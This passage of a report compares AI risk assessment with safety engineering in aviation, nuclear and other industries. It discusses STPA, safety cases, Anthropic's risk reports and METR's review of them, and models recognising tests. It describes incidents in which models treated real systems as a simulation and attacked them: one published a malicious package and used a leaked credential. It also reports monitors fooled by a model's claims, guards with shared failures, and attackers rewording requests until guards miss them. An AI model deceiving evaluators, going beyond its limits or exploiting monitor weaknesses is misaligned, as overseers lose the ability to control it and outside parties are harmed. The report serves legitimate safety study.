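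Mylius found several kinds of cause that the earlier paper had not made explicit:

- A safeguard could have a software fault that nobody notices, because nothing checks that it worked.
- The model could persuade the person who checks its work to approve something harmful.
- Staff could detect a theft but delay shutting the model down, because the company wants to finish urgent research and its security team has no authority to overrule the research managers.

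The third cause resembles the pressures at NASA before the Challenger accident. Testing the model alone would not reveal it, because it depends on who has power in the company and what they want. An FMEA of the equipment would probably miss it too, since every machine could be working properly.

Most of the inputs were assumptions. Mylius started with a ready-made list of 18 hazards and took the description of the safeguards from the earlier paper, not from a real company. The detailed analysis covered one loss, one hazard and four unsafe actions. It shows that STPA can produce plausible and specific scenarios for an AI company, but not how likely they are or whether real companies already prevent them. The comparison with the earlier paper is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because that paper was not meant to be complete and Mylius accepts that another systematic method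 might have found the same causes.

Trying STPA need not take much work. In a trial at Google on the reliability of its online services, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the analysis had come earlier. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns conventional software.

Mylius recommends that an AI company begin by having one or two people analyze one danger, then compare their results with the hazards it already knows about. This comparison would test the method much better than the published example does. Mylius also expects language models to do part of the work, which would make the method cheaper. The company would then rely on one AI system to find the dangers of another, and both might overlook the same things.

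### The trouble with numbers

STPA gives no probabilities, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment would require analysts to estimate how often a model attempts something harmful, how often each safeguard misses it and how much damage follows. Nuclear engineers can take a pump's failure rate from maintenance records, but nobody has comparable records for a catastrophe caused by a scheming model. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method for events without a precedent.

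On a much smaller scale, two of DeepMind's reviewers tried to calculate how strongly each test result supported DeepMind's claims, using the same kind of comparison as for the solvent tank's switch. But the answer depended on how often they assumed a stealthy model would fail on purpose. In an invented example, a model without dangerous stealth would fail a certain test 95% of the time, and a stealthy model would fail it only 10% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure then gives (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.81, which is strong support. An assessor who thinks a stealthy model would usually fail on purpose might raise the 10% to 80%. The measure then falls to (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.09, and failing the test is almost worthless as evidence.

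The figure for the stealthy model is a guess, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. The tests also overlapped. If a result is ten times as likely when the claim is true, two independent results multiply the odds of the claim by 100, but two versions of the same test may multiply them by little more than ten. The reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully but that its results were not directly useful, and they published rough grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead.

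Feakins and colleagues point out a different problem, which is that a catastrophe for all humanity could appear infinitely severe. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a careful company and a reckless one would get the same result.

One suggestion is to use the British ALARP test, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable. If a precaution lowers the chance of human extinction, hardly any cost looks grossly disproportionate, so a company applying the test might never be able to stop adding precautions.

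### Risk reports and METR's verdict

Anthropic has put more of its effort into risk reports, in which it estimates how much danger its models pose and explains its reasoning. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for future duties under the company's policy. They rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside the report. METR also reviewed a later report and found, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

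In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on four kinds of danger. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. It makes eight main claims, some divided into smaller ones. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely to be widespread in a model's behaviour. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as it builds larger models.

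A risk report therefore differs less from a safety case than the debate suggests. The main difference is that in a risk report the company estimates a risk, while in a safety case it argues that the risk is acceptable. Not having to argue this may make it easier to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that the company disclosed, including one in which AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

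METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October 2026. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that METR's staff inside the company later received. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

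Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

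Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This weakens the company's rating as evidence, because Anthropic might have given a more dangerous model the same rating. The reviewers based their own agreement with the rating on their judgement of what the models could do.

That makes it an inability argument, like DeepMind's, and such arguments weaken as models improve. The security blog post reports that Anthropic was already less sure of its "low" rating for the risk of AI automating AI research, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Running the same tests again can't show what such a model is unable to do, so a company in that position needs harder tests or has to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, which METR trusted less.

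## Which inherited assumptions general-purpose models break

Some of what reviewers criticised at DeepMind and Anthropic comes from assumptions about the system under study that are built into the borrowed methods, and harder tests would not fix it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an aircraft's autopilot, into eight steps, which help to locate these assumptions. The last column of the table applies each step to a general-purpose model.

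| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail | Depends on products that may not exist yet |
| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the altitude within a set range | Almost anything a user asks |
| 3. Look for hazards | The nose drops without a command | Most hazards depend on the product |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Nobody can say how rare a failure must be without knowing what it would do |
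| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | One bad sensor must not force a dive | There is no complete list of hazards to check against |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Compare two sensors and disconnect if they disagree | Training produces behaviour that nobody specified |
| 7. Check that the finished system meets its requirements | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests |
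| 8. Argue that all this makes the system safe enough | A safety case for one aircraft type | An argument with gaps from every earlier step |

### An unknown use

A learned component such as a pedestrian detector makes steps 6 and 7 hard, because nobody can write down how the network works and check the network against that description. Its developers can still complete steps 1 to 5. The SMIRK team, for instance, specified a clear day, an empty rural road and a top speed. The developer of a general-purpose model has the same trouble with steps 6 and 7 and can't complete steps 1 to 5 either, because other people will decide what the model is used for.

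Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most difficult and prone to failure. They point out that research on "guaranteed safe" AI, which aims to verify an AI system against a formal safety specification, explicitly covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. Such verification would probably not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the plane's flight-control software met its requirements.

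The company that builds a product on the model could do the first five steps instead. If it sells a service that answers patients' questions, it can find out who the patients are and how a wrong answer might harm them. But it usually can't see how the developer trained the model, so it would struggle with steps 6 and 7. The operator of a nuclear site can do all eight steps itself or order its suppliers to help. With a general-purpose model, the necessary knowledge is split between companies that may never speak to each other.

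Even a company that knows its own product can overlook something important. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than expected, because operators no longer walked around the plant, where experienced ones used to notice trouble from a whiff of oil or a change of sound. In another example, an engineer changed some data that his wafer-measuring software collected for its own use, and people elsewhere in the factory complained because they had come to depend on that data. Every update to a general-purpose model carries the same risk, in products its developer has never seen.

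AI companies have mostly responded by planning for the worst uses they can think of, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Bloomfield and Rushby find this approach plausible but object that nobody has explained how the companies chose those cases. Bloomfield and Rushby would also take some representative everyday uses through all eight steps, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale.

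### Safety in the model and safety in use

McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety to mean work on the model itself, where researchers measure what it can do and adjust it if they find something dangerous. In "downstream" safety, engineers work on a product in its setting and trace how a fault could cause harm there.

The two groups can judge the same test result very differently. In some evaluations, attackers got models to break their rules in tens of percent of attempts, while a safety engineer may want no more than one dangerous failure in a million. McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the models were unacceptable, because acceptability depends on what a successful attack leads to. Tricking a recipe assistant into swearing does little harm, but the same trick could be disastrous if the model controls a chemical plant.

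McDermid and colleagues would like upstream tests to produce a list of typical ways in which models go wrong, which downstream engineers could use much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. They present this list as research still to be done. One entry might be poor performance in conditions unlike the training data, which would prompt an engineer working on a car to ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in ways that matter. This approach resembles car makers' "safety element out of context", except that a motor supplier has only a few layouts to consider.

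In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that developers can settle most safety questions by examining a model. They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the page, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They would rather rely on email scanners and lists of harmful sites. They also think a developer can judge a user's purpose better by reviewing hundreds of past requests than a model can from one.

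Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to ruling out safeguards in either the model or the product around it in advance, because some work better in one and some in the other. That seems right, since a refusal, like a door lock, can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for requests whose harmless and harmful versions look identical, and less useful for AI agents, which can do damage that no user asked for.

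### Tests that a model can recognise

Engineers can learn about real accidents from a crash test because the car behaves the same way in the laboratory as on the road. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately broken this assumption with software that recognised emissions tests and cut the car's pollution only during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, so it may also behave differently when tested.

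In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work, although they used different transcripts.

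These studies measure an ability, but they do not show that models use it unprompted during ordinary work or that using it changes their behavior. The scores could also be too low, since a model might deliberately underperform.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six openly available models. In all six they found a signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary chats better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. Part of the signal may reflect style, because maths problems don't look like chats. Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so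 often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computers during what their instructions called a simulation. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave well in a test and badly in real use. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described three of the incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added the fourth and changed the explanation.

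All four happened in exercises that one outside company built. The model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated.

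In July Anthropic largely took such statements at face value. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might do harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

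Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In replays, the model went on to access the company's system about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

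Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real, so it built one afterwards. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake. This time they were right, so the exercise can't establish what they would do on the real internet.

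The results also show that harm depends on both the model and its setting. If someone had disconnected the internet as planned, no outside system would have been harmed. But when Anthropic put eight models through the same exercise, their rates of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%, so the choice of model also made a large difference.

### Two guards with a shared weakness

Anthropic expects each layer of protection to fail sometimes and relies on the other layers to catch the problem. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI also lists it as a core principle. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently.

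If two guards each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same action once in a million cases. If a tenth of each guard's misses come from a cause that also defeats the other, both fail in about 1/1,000 × 1/10 of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Reliability engineers call that fraction, here one tenth, the beta factor. Adding a third guard with the same weakness leaves the rate at about one in 10,000, whereas assuming independence would give one in a billion.

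In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested guards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions that the guards should have blocked. One guard used 174 fixed rules to look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI models acting as judges.

| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
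|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. If the two guards in the earlier example shared half their failures, they would fail together about once in 2,000 cases.

Part of the overlap exists because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of that part ranged from 32% to 62%, so the data do not show how much comes from similarities between the models. Yang also found that a guard's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value in a group. Adding rules to the fixed list reduced its misses by 20%, but the AI judges already stopped every additional action it caught.

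AI models that write software also tend to share mistakes, as separate teams of human programmers do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by 12 AI models. Letting five of them vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent.

In an example from Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions when Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 record, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But Anthropic's newest monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested.

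All these rates describe a fixed set of actions, and an attacker can change the set. Pipes rust whether or not anyone inspects them, but an attacker looks for the requests that the guards miss. If two guards together miss one harmful request in 10,000, a program that keeps rewording the request has about a 63% chance of getting through within 10,000 attempts. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, and the guards may miss it every time until someone notices.

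A safeguard's failure rate depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that the same safeguard failed 3% of the time against one automated attacker and 19% against another. Yang warns that even combining rules with a judge may fail, since someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

### A record of service

Older industries rely on service experience as well as tests. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer asks how anyone can know that airliners are as reliable as regulators require, when no test could run long enough to show it. He argues that formal assessments explain less of this knowledge than regulators suggest. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and keep most of what already works. Large numbers of similar aircraft then fly for decades, investigators study the accidents,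 and engineers remove the causes from designs still in use.

If Downer is right, an AI company can't match the reliability of airliners by copying aviation's assessments. The argument is hard to test because slow change, strict certification and large fleets developed together, and nobody can separate their effects. But it does explain how airliners can be so safe when nobody can directly check the calculations behind their approval.

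AI models change much faster than the products these standards were written for. Anthropic's September report compares eight of its production models, and the company was still working on one of the oldest, Claude Opus 4.6, that January. A model that people used for ten million hours a day would reach a billion hours in 100 days, but the count normally restarts with each new model because the previous model's record may not apply to it.

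Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The average score on Anthropic's ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, rose from about 2.4 for the earlier Mythos Preview to 4 for Mythos 5, then fell to 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

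The later improvement suggests that AI companies can learn from incidents, as aviation does. Aviation could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the industry intact. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for recovery when a technology is new and some failures are acceptable. They don't think this approach applies directly where a failure would be irreversible, but they suggest using it to detect near misses early.

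### What engineers can do with a model but not with an aircraft

General-purpose models are arguably easier to study, in some ways, than anything in the older industries. A developer can copy a model exactly, run thousands of copies at once and restart any of them from an earlier point, whereas a crash investigator can't put the same crew back in the cockpit ten minutes before the crash and change one instrument. Anthropic did the equivalent with Opus 4.7 and found within a few experiments that a notice about permission mattered far more than evidence that the company was real.

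Developers can also run experiments on training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of the exercises about limits. That copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. To find out whether team training works, a hospital has to compare hospitals with different staff and patients, and the answer may still be in dispute ten years later.

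Records are also far more complete. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. England's hospitals could not follow up most of their incident reports.

Running many copies of a model at once removes part of the limit on testing. By the 3 / *r* rule, showing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks takes 3 million tasks without a failure. If each task takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies can finish them in 50 hours. But the rule assumes that the tests represent real use, which is harder to ensure when a model can recognise a test.

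Engineers can also look inside a model, though so far with limited success. Anthropic's measurements of internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the internal signal for a test made models more likely to write about being tested. But on individual questions, the signal barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

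These advantages help most once someone knows what to look for. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident, which was discovered only in August. The replays explained behaviour that its pre-release tests had not revealed. Anthropic could therefore investigate these incidents more thoroughly than most accident investigators can, but it was no better at foreseeing them.

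### Arguing from famous cases

This report compares AI with a few older industries, and some critics doubt that such comparisons are useful. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposed rules for AI do not address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. A historian might object instead that people remember Piper Alpha, the Nimrod and the surgical checklist because something dramatic happened.

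Selective reporting can badly distort the apparent rate of failure. If 20 of 100 transfers of safety practices fail, and historians write about ten of the failures and five of the successes, two-thirds of the well-known cases will be failures, although the true rate is one in five. The failure rate can also look too low, since companies advertise practices that seemed to work and quietly drop those that didn't.

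There are also too few cases. If three of eight transfers failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%, even if the eight were a fair sample. They wouldn't be, and they wouldn't be independent either, because railways and car makers both adapted IEC 61508 and a weakness in that standard could make both transfers fail. Whoever draws up the list also decides what counts as a failure. So a count of past transfers can't give the probability that a practice will work for AI.

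A single case can still disprove a general claim, as when DeepMind's reviewers used the CrowdStrike update to disprove the premise about human employees. It can also suggest a cause to look for elsewhere. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved reports it had not read, after the company that wrote them had given the impression that the work was finished. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's statement that nothing around it was real. In both cases the checker relied on an account from the party it was checking. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest an experiment in which the checker repeats the review without that account, to see whether it reaches a different conclusion. Anthropic could do this with its monitor, although nobody can repeat the Nimrod review that way.
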